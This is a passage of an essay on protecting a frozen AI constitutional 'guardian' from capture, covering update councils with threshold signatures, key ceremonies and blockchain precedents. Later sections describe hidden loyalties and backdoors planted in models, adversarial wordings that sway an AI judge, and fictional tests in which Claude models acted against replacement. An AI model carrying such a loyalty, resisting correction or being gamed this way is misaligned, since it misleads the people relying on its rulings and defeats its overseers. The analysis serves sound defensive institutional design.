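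An operator who recognises a test can cheat on it. Wu and colleagues describe a provider that sends suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to another, and they note that keeping the questions secret only delays this. The agency could easily spot the test questions, since a request for a random number looks nothing like a petition about term limits. Even if a test finds that the answers differ from the reference, it doesn't show what changed or whether anyone intended it.

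Hidden marks in a model's text have a related gap. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to favour a secret set of words when summarising their reasoning. An auditor with the key can detect this preference. The mark can show that a summary is consistent with the claimed model, but the accompanying answer may have come from elsewhere.

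Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. Re-running a case also requires the agency to supply the weights and the full text of the case. By month 20 the president's appointees would have no reason to hand these over, so the law that creates the guardian has to require their publication from the start and give no legal effect to any ruling issued without them.

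## Who should hold the power to approve an update?

A registry records changes to the guardian, but someone has to decide whether to allow them. The simplest rule during a three-year ban on retuning is that nobody can approve an update, but a guardian with a serious fault may need repair before its term ends. If the agency can approve its own repairs, the president's appointees can retune the guardian and call it a repair. Threshold approval gives a key to each of n people or institutions and makes an update valid only if at least t of them sign it.

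The republic could set up an update council of nine key holders and require six of them to sign each update. The guardian's computers would store the nine public keys. When someone proposes a new version, each holder who agrees signs the hash of that version's manifest. Before loading anything, a computer computes the hash itself, checks the signatures against the stored keys, and starts only if at least six different holders have signed.

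The computers must also reject any version older than the latest one installed. Otherwise the agency could reload a version that the council replaced because of a flaw, since its six signatures are still valid. The list of public keys needs the same protection as the guardian, because an agency that could edit the list could substitute nine keys of its own and approve updates itself.

### One shared key or nine signatures

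The council could share a single private key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A dealer splits the key into nine shares, any six of which can rebuild it. The simplest version requires only two shares. The key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can draw it and read off the key, while one holder alone learns nothing about the key. To require six shares, the dealer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

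Rebuilding the key puts all of it on one machine, and the machine's operator could keep a copy. Newer schemes let six holders produce a signature without assembling the key. In both cases the public sees one signature and usually can't tell which six holders took part.

With separate signatures, everyone can see who approved. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) presents such a system for deciding whether an AI agent may resume work after a fault halts it. Each approver signs the same record, which contains the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it, and the list of approvers can change only through another signed decision. When the rule required two keys, all 2,000 simulated attempts to pass a decision with one stolen key failed. This confirms that the software counts signatures correctly. The system can't stop approvers from signing something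 malicious, though they can't later deny having signed it.

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), argues that committees let responsibility for AI decisions disappear, and calls for a named person behind each consequential one. But names also help anyone who bribes or threatens key holders to check whether they obeyed, which is why voters have secret ballots. Under the paper's proposal, the public would learn who made a decision, but only a supervisor would learn who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely. That would not work for a council of nine, since publishing the names of six who approved would reveal the three who did not. Separate signatures, which show who approved, still seem the better choice if the holders have secure posts, because a secret approval would leave the public with nobody to question.

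### The arithmetic of a nine-member council

Suppose a president has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each of nine holders. There are 84 ways to pick six holders out of nine, and the chance of capturing exactly the six in any given pick is 0.3⁶ × 0.7³, or about 0.00025. The chance of capturing exactly six holders is therefore about 2.1 per cent. Adding the chances of capturing seven, eight or nine brings the chance of capturing at least six to about 2.5 per cent.

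A high threshold makes capture harder, but it also makes repairs harder because any four holders can block an update by refusing to sign or being unavailable. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, four or more will be unavailable about 0.8 per cent of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance that the president captures enough holders | Chance that absences block a repair |
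|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.002% | 61% |

Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the rule for rocket launches, under which any station can hold the launch by answering "no-go". The last row shows how much that rule would hinder a council whose members are sometimes ill or abroad. Deliberate obstruction is also more likely than absence. A president with a 30 per cent chance of capturing each holder has a 27 per cent chance of capturing the four needed to block a repair, about eleven times the chance of capturing enough to force an update. It would therefore be much easier for a president to preserve a flaw in the guardian than to create one.

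All these figures assume that the holders decide independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If one party appoints six loyal holders, it is certain to capture the council. With three loyal holders, the president needs three of the remaining six and has a 26 per cent chance of getting them. The chance rises to 47 per cent with four loyal holders and 76 per cent with five. Even with staggered 18-year terms, a two-term president who makes every appointment could fill four or five seats.

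Holders with different appointers may still yield to pressure at the same time. Suppose the president's chance of capturing each holder is 20 per cent in an ordinary year but 70 per cent during a state of emergency, and one year in five has an emergency. The average is still 30 per cent, but the chance of capturing six of the nine holders rises from 2.5 to about 15 per cent. A shared weakness in the signing devices would have a similar effect. Nine keys protect the guardian well only if the holders owe their jobs to different people, keep their keys in different places and buy their signing devices from different makers.

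### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A security extension adds signatures that let computers detect false answers, and all those signatures trace back to one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. It usually holds four ceremonies a year, in which staff use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months.

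The ceremonies divide the work among several parties. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, prepares the request and sends it to ICANN for signing, according to CircleID (2023). Volunteers from around the world hold keys to safe-deposit boxes containing smart cards, and a signing device needs three of its seven cards to start, according to Stackscale, a hosting company. Fourteen of these volunteers attended the first ceremony in 2010, CircleID (2010) reported. ICANN livestreams each ceremony, and staff follow a written script while the volunteers and an outside auditor watch.

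APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers, reports that a failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days. The volunteer worries more that both sites are in the United States, so a government decision to restrict access could keep foreign key holders out. A guardian's council could avoid that by letting holders keep their own keys abroad and sign from there.

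Key holders also leave, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the official list, records 19 replacements by the end of 2025, 14 of them since 2022. It also shows that in April 2020, early in the pandemic, a single ceremony signed enough keys for nine months. ICANN could work ahead because the next quarter's keys are routine, but a guardian's council could not, because signing off on an unknown future repair would authorize any change at all.

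The comparison is also limited because the volunteers do not have to judge whether what is being signed is wise. They check that the staff follow the script, and they never handle the root key themselves. The guardian's key holders would have to decide whether a change to a model corrects an error or favours the president, and following a script cannot settle that question.

### Councils and delays on blockchains

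A blockchain is a ledger that many independently owned computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and it often holds money. Developers need a way to change the program if they want to fix it later, but whoever can change it can usually take the money. Many projects have therefore given this power to a council whose members must sign changes together.

Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has a security council of 12 people elected by holders of its token. In an emergency, any nine members can approve an immediate change to the software, while ordinary upgrades take effect only after a delay. The rules are meant to limit any one organisation to three seats, one fewer than it would need to block a decision alone.

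The Ronin network, built for an online game, shows what can happen without such a cap. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, but the game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. It could also sign for a fifth, because another organisation had lent it access during a busy period and never revoked it. In March 2022 hackers obtained all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis alone. They took more than $600 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

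Independent signers can still approve the wrong thing. In February 2025 hackers altered the web page that staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, used to review transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer, but they were approving a replacement for the program that controlled the wallet, and the hackers took about $1.5 billion. If the agency supplies the screen the guardian's key holders use to read a proposed update, it could deceive them in the same way. Each holder should obtain the files separately, compute the manifest's hash on a machine the agency has never had access to, and sign that hash.

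A time delay lets people other than the approvers examine a change before it takes effect. A smart contract can hold an approved change in a public queue for a fixed period, during which users who dislike it can withdraw their money. Citizens can't withdraw from a constitution, but they could test the new version. If the republic imposed a 60-day delay, universities and opposition parties could run every earlier case through the proposed guardian and publish the rulings that changed. At 40 cases a year, the old version would hear six or seven more cases during the delay. It should also finish every case already filed when the new version takes over, as at a scheduled handover.

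Delays also slow honest repairs. In September 2021, a faulty update to the lending service Compound began giving some users far too many of its tokens. The developers understood the fault quickly, but the service's rules delayed any correction by about a week, while tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens were at risk.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents*, by Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), suggests another device, meant for AI agents that try to take irreversible actions such as releasing software. A gatekeeper program blocks the action unless separate authorities have each signed a different fact, for example that the tests passed and that reviewers approved. Each signature applies to one request and expires. The council's computers could likewise require a signed test report and proof that the version is in the registry, in addition to six votes, though each extra condition would give someone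 else a veto. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that the scheme depends on the authorities being independent and keeping their keys safe.

### Destroying the keys

The surest way to stop anyone from misusing the power to update is to abolish it. In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't trace them, permanently gave up control of its main contracts. In May 2023, an attacker took over the service's governance by tricking voters into approving a malicious proposal, but could not take the deposits in those contracts.

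The US government could not stop the contracts either. In 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, but the contracts kept running throughout the sanctions. Users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covered the property of foreign persons, and the court reasoned that the contracts were not property because nobody can own a contract that nobody can alter or keep others from using. The court left it to Congress to change the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

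A guardian beyond anyone's control would be safe from the president, but nobody could correct it if it misread the constitution. A fixed term limits the damage, since a fault discovered in month 20 would last another 16 months at most. The panel would also have to destroy the power to approve updates in a way that people could verify, because nine holders who say they have burned their keys may have kept copies. Tornado Cash's contracts no longer recognised any owner, and anyone could read that in the code. The panel could similarly install computers that have no list of update keys and accept only one manifest.

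Destroying the keys suits a guardian with a narrow task and a short term. A wider task or a longer term makes a serious error more likely, which makes an update council worth its risks.

### Who should sit on the council?

The governing majority has a fair claim to some seats on the approving body, because it answers to voters and has to live with a faulty guardian. The opposition has the strongest motive to refuse a change that favours the president, but it may also refuse a good one, and a dominant party can sponsor a compliant rival party to fill the opposition's seats. Judges can tell a correction from a reinterpretation, but a president who has already packed the courts would control their seats too. A foreign court or an international body is hard for the president to threaten, but voters may resent its power, and foreign governments have their own preferences about who governs.

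Citizens chosen by lot don't owe their seats to a political party. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would serve two-year terms, beginning with three months of briefings. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values of an AI model, from drafts by companies, researchers and the public. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Frazier designed the council to give the public a say in those values, not to decide whether a particular change to a model is honest.

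Citizens could still do part of that second job. They can read 20 rulings that would come out differently and ask why, even though they can't inspect a trillion weights. Their independence would depend on who runs the lottery and who briefs them. In Frazier's plan, government and industry experts compile the training materials, and a federal AI centre would probably vet them. In the republic, the equivalent body might be the president's own agency. The citizens would also need a way to sign for themselves, because a clerk who signed after their vote would control the key. Each citizen could have a separate key, with the seat's signature requiring, say, 67 of the 100.

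In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose a different body, a court inside an AI company that would interpret the company's constitution for its model. Five to seven full-time staff would take hard cases flagged by users, invite public comments and publish reasoned opinions, and the company would train later models on those opinions. The court is meant to let the rules develop through continual small adjustments, which is nearly the opposite of a commitment not to retune. They want the judges to be employees by default because the judges need technical knowledge and because outsiders can't change the weights. For a guardian, this would give the power to approve updates to the people who make them.

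Their account of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions, is more useful here. They blame its weakness partly on its part-time members and partly on Meta's freedom to refuse its recommendations. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. An update council with signing keys would not have to rely on persuasion, because the guardian's computers would reject an update without its signatures. The council would also benefit from having full-time members and publishing its reasons.

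One possible division gives two seats each to the governing majority, the opposition, the courts and the citizens, and one to a foreign or international body. The president's party would then need four of the other seven holders. If it has a 30 per cent chance of winning over each one, it will get four about 13 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, it will get them 0.3 per cent of the time. Protection therefore depends both on how the seats are divided and on choosing holders who have secure terms and don't need the president's favour afterwards. The holders should also be different people from the panel that chooses the guardian, because otherwise a president who captured one body would control both.

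### The vendor as a selector

The vendor has none of those seats, but it is a selector even if the law never calls it one. It trained the model, would probably write any repair that the council votes on, and may also run the computers.

The US government made a similar argument about Anthropic in 2026. The company's military contracts barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March the department declared the company's products a supply-chain risk and ordered their removal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an official's memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights." Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational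 control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," MeriTalk reported.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that the company can't access, change or shut down Claude once it is running inside a secure government system. The deployed model is "static", and the government can test any aspect of its behaviour before deployment. Anthropic had also offered contract language disclaiming any veto over military operations. It argued that Congress had written the law to address covert sabotage by hostile actors, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

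On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute covers any manipulation that could deny the government a product's function, whatever the motive. It answered the claim that a deployed model is static by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

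Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a parallel designation under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

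The ruling interprets a procurement law and does not find that Anthropic ever tampered with a deployed model. The majority and the company were partly describing different things, since Anthropic's argument concerns the copy already installed and the court's concerns the next one. An army wants the newest model, so it has to trust the maker again with every release. A guardian that decides term limits can stay unchanged for three years. If the state runs the machines itself, the vendor then loses most of its influence between contests, though it still has influence over the original training, the successor and any repair in between.

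The dispute also shows how a government can pressure a vendor. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. A president who can't capture six key holders might instead threaten the vendor's other contracts until it writes a "repair" that secretly makes the guardian more lenient towards incumbents, then let an honest council approve it.

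The council should therefore treat the vendor as an interested party. As with Verisign and ICANN, the company that prepares an update should not also approve it. If the weights are public, the council can also ask a rival company to write the repair or to look for tricks in it. A vendor with the only copy of the weights could block any repair by declining to write it.

### Keys and the machines that check them

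A signature has no effect on a computer that doesn't check it. When ICANN prepared to replace the root key for the first time, the Internet Society (2017) reminded the operators of servers that check DNS signatures that they had to act themselves. During preparations for the next replacement, a Verisign study found that about 90 per cent of such servers had accepted the new key, according to LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. Operators can also switch the checking off, and ICANN's key-signing ceremonies then don't protect the people who use those servers.

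The president's appointees could bypass the council's nine keys by setting up a second computer that loads whatever they like. The electoral commission, the courts and the newspapers should therefore check the six signatures on their own machines before treating a ruling as genuine.

Even a blockchain's rules depend on which software the owners of its computers choose to run. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose contract nobody could alter, and moved about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Most of the network's operators installed new software that moved the money back, while a minority kept the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic. The change took weeks of public argument among thousands of people who could each refuse it. The republic's agency owns all of the guardian's servers, so it could install an update without persuading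 anyone.

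## How could selectors change the outcomes while leaving the guardian untouched?

Suppose the weights match their hash, the prompt is the one in the manifest, no president has captured six key holders, and newspapers re-run every ruling. With every protection working, the president's appointees cannot retune the guardian. But the president needs only one result, and governments have long known how to get the results they want from courts without changing any judge's mind. At least seven of their methods would work on an AI.

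### Choosing a guardian with a hidden loyalty

Presidents often appoint judges based on how they expect those judges to vote. Volokh thinks this can be legitimate, but objects to narrower motives such as protecting the president's business or blocking a criminal investigation. With an AI, a selector could go further and have someone train it to be loyal. Volokh imagines a court secretly reprogrammed to respond to certain cues, and calls this a "Manchurian Candidate scenario", after the novel about a brainwashed soldier.

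In that story, hackers alter a court that is already sitting. A selector who gets the same loyalty into a candidate before the freeze doesn't need to hack anything later. The hash, the registry and the nine keys would preserve that loyalty for the guardian's whole term.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting the US government's AI systems, describe three grades of such tampering. A general political slant is the easiest to find because it appears whenever someone asks about politics, although people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor, which affects the model only when a cue appears, is harder to find and already feasible. They worry most about a model that looks for chances to help a secret master without needing a cue. They judged that existing models could not do this but might soon be able to. Their report and the position paper *AIs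 with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* both say that tests of a model's answers can miss hidden loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne propose four defences and consider all of them underdeveloped. Developers should secure their computers, keep logs that nobody can alter, and require several people to approve a model before it goes into use. They should also check the training data and record its source. Auditors should examine the finished model's weights as well as its answers. Operators should monitor the model in use, in case the other defences have failed.

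In the republic, most of this work has to happen before the freeze. A vendor that kept no training records cannot recreate them later, so the panel should make complete records a condition of entering the contest. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a difficult case because executives can often override security rules and pass off unusual access as a business need. The head of the republic's agency could do the same.

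They also suggest buying models from several developers and using each to check the others' work. The republic could install three guardians from different makers and decide cases by majority. If a president had a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each maker, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least two would be 2.8 per cent. Models from different makers are trained on much of the same text, so they may share biases, but a shared loyalty to one president is much less likely. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that governments should not get the tools for evaluating a system from that system's maker.

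### Asking the candidate first

In 1864 Abraham Lincoln wanted a chief justice who would uphold the paper money his government had issued to pay for the Civil War. He reportedly said that he could not ask candidates how they would rule, and would despise any who answered, so he had to choose a man whose opinions he already knew. He chose Salmon Chase, who had issued the money as treasury secretary. In 1870 Chase wrote the Supreme Court's opinion that the government could not force people to accept the paper money for older debts.

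A panel choosing an AI can ask how it would decide particular cases. Volokh imagines politicians running their own test cases after the contest until they are comfortable with the winner. A frozen model will probably decide a real case as it decided the test case if the filings are similar, so selectors who know which disputes are coming may never need to retune it.

Suppose three disputes will matter to the governing party during the guardian's term, and a candidate model has an even chance of giving the party's preferred answer in each. One candidate has a one-in-eight chance of pleasing the party in all three. With 20 independent candidates, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one will. A vendor can produce many variants of one model by varying its training, so a party that controls the contest will usually find one that gives its preferred answer in all three disputes.

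The commitment would still protect the country in disputes nobody foresaw. For example, a panel testing candidates in 2019 would probably not have asked whether a government could postpone an election because of a pandemic. The commitment would also bind later governments, whose interests the original panel did not have in mind.

A dispute over a term limit is easy to foresee because everyone knows years in advance when a president's second term ends. Freezing the choice of guardian therefore offers almost no protection on this question if the president controls the panel when it makes that choice, but it matters a great deal if the president gains control of the agency only afterwards, as in the republic.

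Volokh suggests that evaluators ask only about past cases, an idea he takes from a proposal for human nominees. He also suggests programming the AI to refuse to discuss future cases. He considers this more reliable than a human nominee's silence, because a human might answer in private. But selectors with a copy of the weights could remove the refusal from their copy and ask it about future cases.

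Choosing each guardian one term ahead would be a better safeguard. The panel would pick a model today, publish its hash, and install it in three years, when different people might be in office. The US Constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. The drawback is that each guardian would be an older model by the time it was installed. Alternatively, the panel could approve five candidates and choose one by public lottery. If the opposition nominated two of the five, the president's party would have at most a 60 per cent chance of getting a guardian it had picked.

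### Controlling the cases and the facts

In *Godden v Hales*, James II relied on a staged case as well as new judges. Godden was Hales's coachman and sued him by arrangement to give the court a suitable case. Governments can also restrict who may bring a case. After communism, Hungary let anyone ask its constitutional court to review a law, but under the constitution that took effect in 2012, people can no longer challenge laws that do not affect them.

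In the republic, the president's party could arrange a friendly case. A minor former office-holder might ask whether a few months as acting president count as a term, while an opponent who secretly supports the president argues the other side badly. The ruling would become a precedent that the guardian would read when the president's own case arrived.

Lawyers who try this with human judges have to guess what will work, whereas the agency can test its attempts on a copy of the guardian. Volokh thinks it conceivable, though perhaps unlikely, that particular words could sharply change an AI judge's decision. If one wording in a thousand had that effect, someone who tried 5,000 wordings would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked.

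The government also supplies many of the facts. The agency would breach the manifest if it changed how the guardian retrieves documents, but not if a ministry filed a false certificate about when the president took office. The guardian would then apply the correct rule to a false date, and anyone who re-ran the case would get the same answer.

To make this harder, the law could let any party in parliament, or any thousand citizens, bring a case or join an existing one. A genuine opponent could then challenge both the arguments and the certificate. A human court could hear witnesses and settle any facts still in dispute before the guardian ruled. Outsiders could also reword the filings without changing their meaning and run the case again to see whether the ruling depended on one odd phrase.

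### Adding guardians that outvote it

By early 1937 the US Supreme Court had struck down important parts of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic reform programme. Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each sitting justice who was older than 70 and a half and had served at least ten years (Kennedy, History.com). The plan allowed at most six extra justices, which would have enlarged the Court from nine to 15 (EBSCO, *Supreme Court-Packing Fight*).

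Roosevelt said the Court needed greater efficiency and "new blood". According to Teaching American History, the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that he really wanted to "change the decisions of the Court". Although his party had a large majority in the Senate, the committee called for an emphatic rejection of the bill, and it failed.

Roosevelt got much of what he wanted anyway. That spring the Court began upholding New Deal laws. The Supreme Court Historical Society (2022) recounts that Justice Willis Van Devanter, one of the Court's conservatives, announced his retirement in May, after Congress had quietly let justices retire on full salary. Historians disagree about how much the plan contributed to the Court's shift, partly because Justice Owen Roberts had cast a decisive vote before Roosevelt announced it. Still, a threat that nobody carries out may sway human judges, whereas it would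 not change a frozen guardian's rulings, so the president would have to persuade parliament to pass the law.

Once it passed, it would be easier to carry out than with human judges, because two new guardians could outvote the original and both could be copies of the same compliant model. The method can succeed with human judges too. In 2011, Hungary's parliament enlarged the constitutional court from 11 members to 15, and the governing party had enough votes to choose the new judges alone.

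The constitution could fix the number of guardians and let any increase take effect only at the next scheduled contest. This rule matters even more if the republic starts with three guardians to protect against hidden loyalties. The president would then need four more to outvote a unanimous three, but people used to a panel of AI systems might see a larger panel as a technical improvement, especially if the government said that more models would make fewer mistakes.

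### Taking the case away

William McCardle edited a newspaper in Mississippi after the Civil War, when the US Army governed much of the South. The army arrested him over his editorials, and he appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 law. Many in Congress feared that the justices would use his case to declare military rule unconstitutional. On 27 March 1868, after the Court had heard the arguments but before it ruled, Congress repealed the part of the law that allowed the appeal.

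The Court accepted this in *Ex parte McCardle* (1869) and dismissed the case. In the opinion, which OpenJurist's *Ex parte McCardle* reproduces, Chief Justice Chase wrote, "Without jurisdiction the court cannot proceed at all in any cause." But he read the repeal narrowly, as EBSCO's *Ex Parte McCardle* notes. It ended appeals under the 1867 law but left older routes open, and the Court used one later that year to accept another prisoner's case in *Ex parte Yerger*. In *United States v. Klein* (1872), the Court went further and refused to obey a law that used jurisdiction to dictate the outcome of certain claims.

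In 2010 Hungary's constitutional court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance payments. Parliament responded by amending the constitution to stop the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, then passed the tax again.

The republic's parliament could similarly send questions about presidential eligibility to a ministry tribunal. Chase and his colleagues could at least decide what the repeal meant, but the guardian might never get to interpret the new law, because the agency could treat that law as a reason not to load the case.

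Volokh's proposal to let a human council decide the most contested questions would create an exit of this kind. Congress could choose those questions by a general rule or case by case, leaving the AI with perhaps 90 per cent of a chief justice's work. A general rule that parliament passes in advance is fairly safe, but case-by-case removal would let a president's majority take the one case that mattered away from the guardian. To prevent this, the republic could set out the guardian's jurisdiction in the constitution, keep every pending case with the guardian, and require the agency to submit any dispute about jurisdiction to the guardian first.

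### Ignoring the ruling

In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Lincoln had no power to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. The army continued to hold the prisoner anyway. Open defiance is riskier for a president who wants an extra term, and none of the 234 incumbents in the study of term-limit evasion simply ignored the constitution. In Niger in 2009, President Mamadou Tandja dissolved the constitutional court after it ruled against a referendum that would let him stay. He held the referendum and won, but the army overthrew him about six months later.

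A government can also ignore a ruling by refusing to publish it. In March 2016 Poland's government would not print a constitutional tribunal judgment in the official journal, arguing that the judges had not followed the legally required procedure. The president's appointees could try the same with the republic's gazette. Parliament could prevent this by making a ruling take effect as soon as a set number of the registry's witnesses had published it.

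Officials may find an AI easier to ignore than a judge, because they can call an unwelcome ruling a malfunction, and the guardian cannot give interviews to defend it. Public weights let universities and newspapers re-run the case. If they all get the same result, the government has to admit that it is defying the guardian the country installed. People still have to carry out the ruling, starting with the electoral commission that prints the ballots.

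### Switching to a copy

Selectors could also leave the guardian running, with every hash intact, and tell the country to obey a different one. The closest precedent is Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft in 2016. DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, reports that The DAO had raised about $250 million on the promise that its code would govern the fund and that nobody could secretly or unilaterally change the record. But the program paid out withdrawals before it updated the customer's balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares it to a cash machine that deducts the money only after handing it over. The thief withdrew repeatedly and took almost 3.7 million ether (Ethereum's currency), about 30 per cent of the fund.

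The developers could not change The DAO's contract, so they proposed changing the ledger that recorded its money. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) records that the change left Ethereum's general rules alone. At an agreed point in the ledger, the new software moved the ether held by a list of accounts into another contract, where investors could reclaim it. The republic's equivalent would be a law that kept both the guardian and the two-term limit but declared that this president's first term did not count.

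Jeffrey Wilcke announced the plan on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). He said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. A poll of ether holders would set the default in one of the main programs, but operators could still choose the other option. Five days later, Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85 per cent of miners, the operators who add entries to the ledger, were using the new version. The new version had moved about 12 million ether, including money that friendly hackers had taken out to protect it from the thief.

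DuPont attributes the outcome partly to the political weight of the foundation and of Buterin, who invented Ethereum. Some opponents argued that "code is law", so the thief had only used the program as written. Others complained that influential supporters of the change had their own money in The DAO, according to Fortune (2016). The opponents' version of the ledger, Ethereum Classic, had a market value of $119 million that September. Opinion may since have moved towards them. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports that when Buterin asked on Twitter in 2019 how large a theft would justify another such change, 63 per cent of almost 14,600 respondents chose "intervention is never ok". They were, however, answering about a hypothetical theft.

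In the republic, the president's party could copy the guardian, add one sentence to the copy's prompt, and pass a law requiring the electoral commission to obey the copy, all without changing the original. Ethereum's dissenters could keep using their own ledger, but a country can have only one president. If the courts followed one guardian and the commission the other, the army might end up choosing between them.

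The best protection is to require many people to agree before the guardian can be replaced. If the constitution names the guardian's manifest, or the procedure for choosing it, a bare majority in parliament cannot replace the guardian. A two-thirds majority and a referendum might be able to, but voters who can amend the term limit should also be able to replace the system that enforces it.

### Which methods can stay secret?

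| Method | What the public would see |
|---|---|
| Hidden loyalty | Nothing, unless an audit finds it |
| Testing candidates on expected cases | The contest, but not private rehearsals |
| Controlling cases and facts | The filings, but not a secret arrangement behind them |
| Adding guardians | A new law and new guardians |
| Removing jurisdiction | A new law |
| Ignoring a ruling | A name on the ballot that the guardian had barred |
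| Switching to a copy | A new law and a second manifest |

Secret retuning is tempting to a president because outsiders will probably miss it. If the president has to pass a law instead, everyone sees it, and a penalty slightly larger than the ruling's value is enough to deter it. A ban on retuning is therefore still useful when it pushes a president into packing or replacing the guardian, even if the president wins. Opponents get a bill to vote against and a date by which to organise, as Roosevelt's opponents did in 1937.

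However, selectors who act openly are not always punished. Hungary's government openly restricted access to its court, enlarged it and cut its jurisdiction, and still won re-election in 2014. A ban on retuning also makes the remaining secret methods more attractive, and hidden loyalties and private rehearsals do most of their damage before the guardian hears its first case. The republic should therefore protect the contest to select the guardian at least as carefully as the machines that run it.

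## What happens when a frozen guardian is wrong or out of date?

Every safeguard that stops the president's appointees from altering the guardian also stops honest people from repairing it. The guardian will probably need some repairs over a three-year term.

### Faults that repeat

A frozen guardian with a fault in its weights tends to make the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a human judge who misreads a statute may read it correctly the next week, or colleagues may outvote the mistake. If one case in 20 triggers the fault and the guardian hears 40 cases a year, it makes two wrong rulings a year. If somebody discovers the fault at a random point in the term, 18 months remain on average, enough time for about three more wrong rulings. The guardian also reads its own rulings as precedents, so early errors can lead to later ones.

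Litigants may learn to exploit a fault in the guardian, which Volokh calls "glitch exploiting". An AI judge that learns from past cases may start to favor whoever uses certain words, because those words happened to appear in winning briefs. He cites a road-sign system in which researchers had planted a fault, so that it read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit, and he notes that people can exploit accidental faults too. Human judges have similar weaknesses, and a litigant may hire a lawyer whom the judge likes. But the guardian hears every case of its kind, and its rulings and filings are public, so other litigants would learn from the first one to win this way.

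The guardian can read new statutes, but its knowledge of the world stops when its training ends. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a proposal for governing American agencies' use of AI, Caputo (2026) gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may handle claims involving long COVID badly. The republic's guardian might accept a certificate or recording forged with tools that did not exist when it was trained.

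The software around the model ages too. If someone discovers that a malformed document can take control of the program that opens filings, a strict freeze forbids patching it. Spare chips will last for one term, but the manufacturer will eventually stop making that type, and differences in how another type rounds numbers could change a close decision.

Values also change. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it for public schools in 1954. By then, every justice who had heard the first case was dead. A guardian without a fixed term could apply its original interpretation indefinitely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* treats very stable institutions as a possible existential risk if their founders choose values badly and leave too little room to revise them.

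### Correctability against independence

AI safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI system or shut it down, a property they call corrigibility. This is mainly because nobody can yet guarantee how a trained model will behave. Some faults appear only in use because testers didn't think to look for them.

A model might even resist correction. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), some Claude models took misaligned actions in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Volokh thought it very hypothetical that an AI judge might want to keep its job, but these tests make it somewhat less so. They don't show that a guardian would bias a ruling to stay in office, but the republic could sensibly bar it from hearing cases about its own replacement.

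The argument against correcting a frozen guardian starts from the fact that repairing it and retuning it are the same operation. A signature check can't distinguish a repair from a retuning, and people may disagree about which one occurred even when they have all the files.

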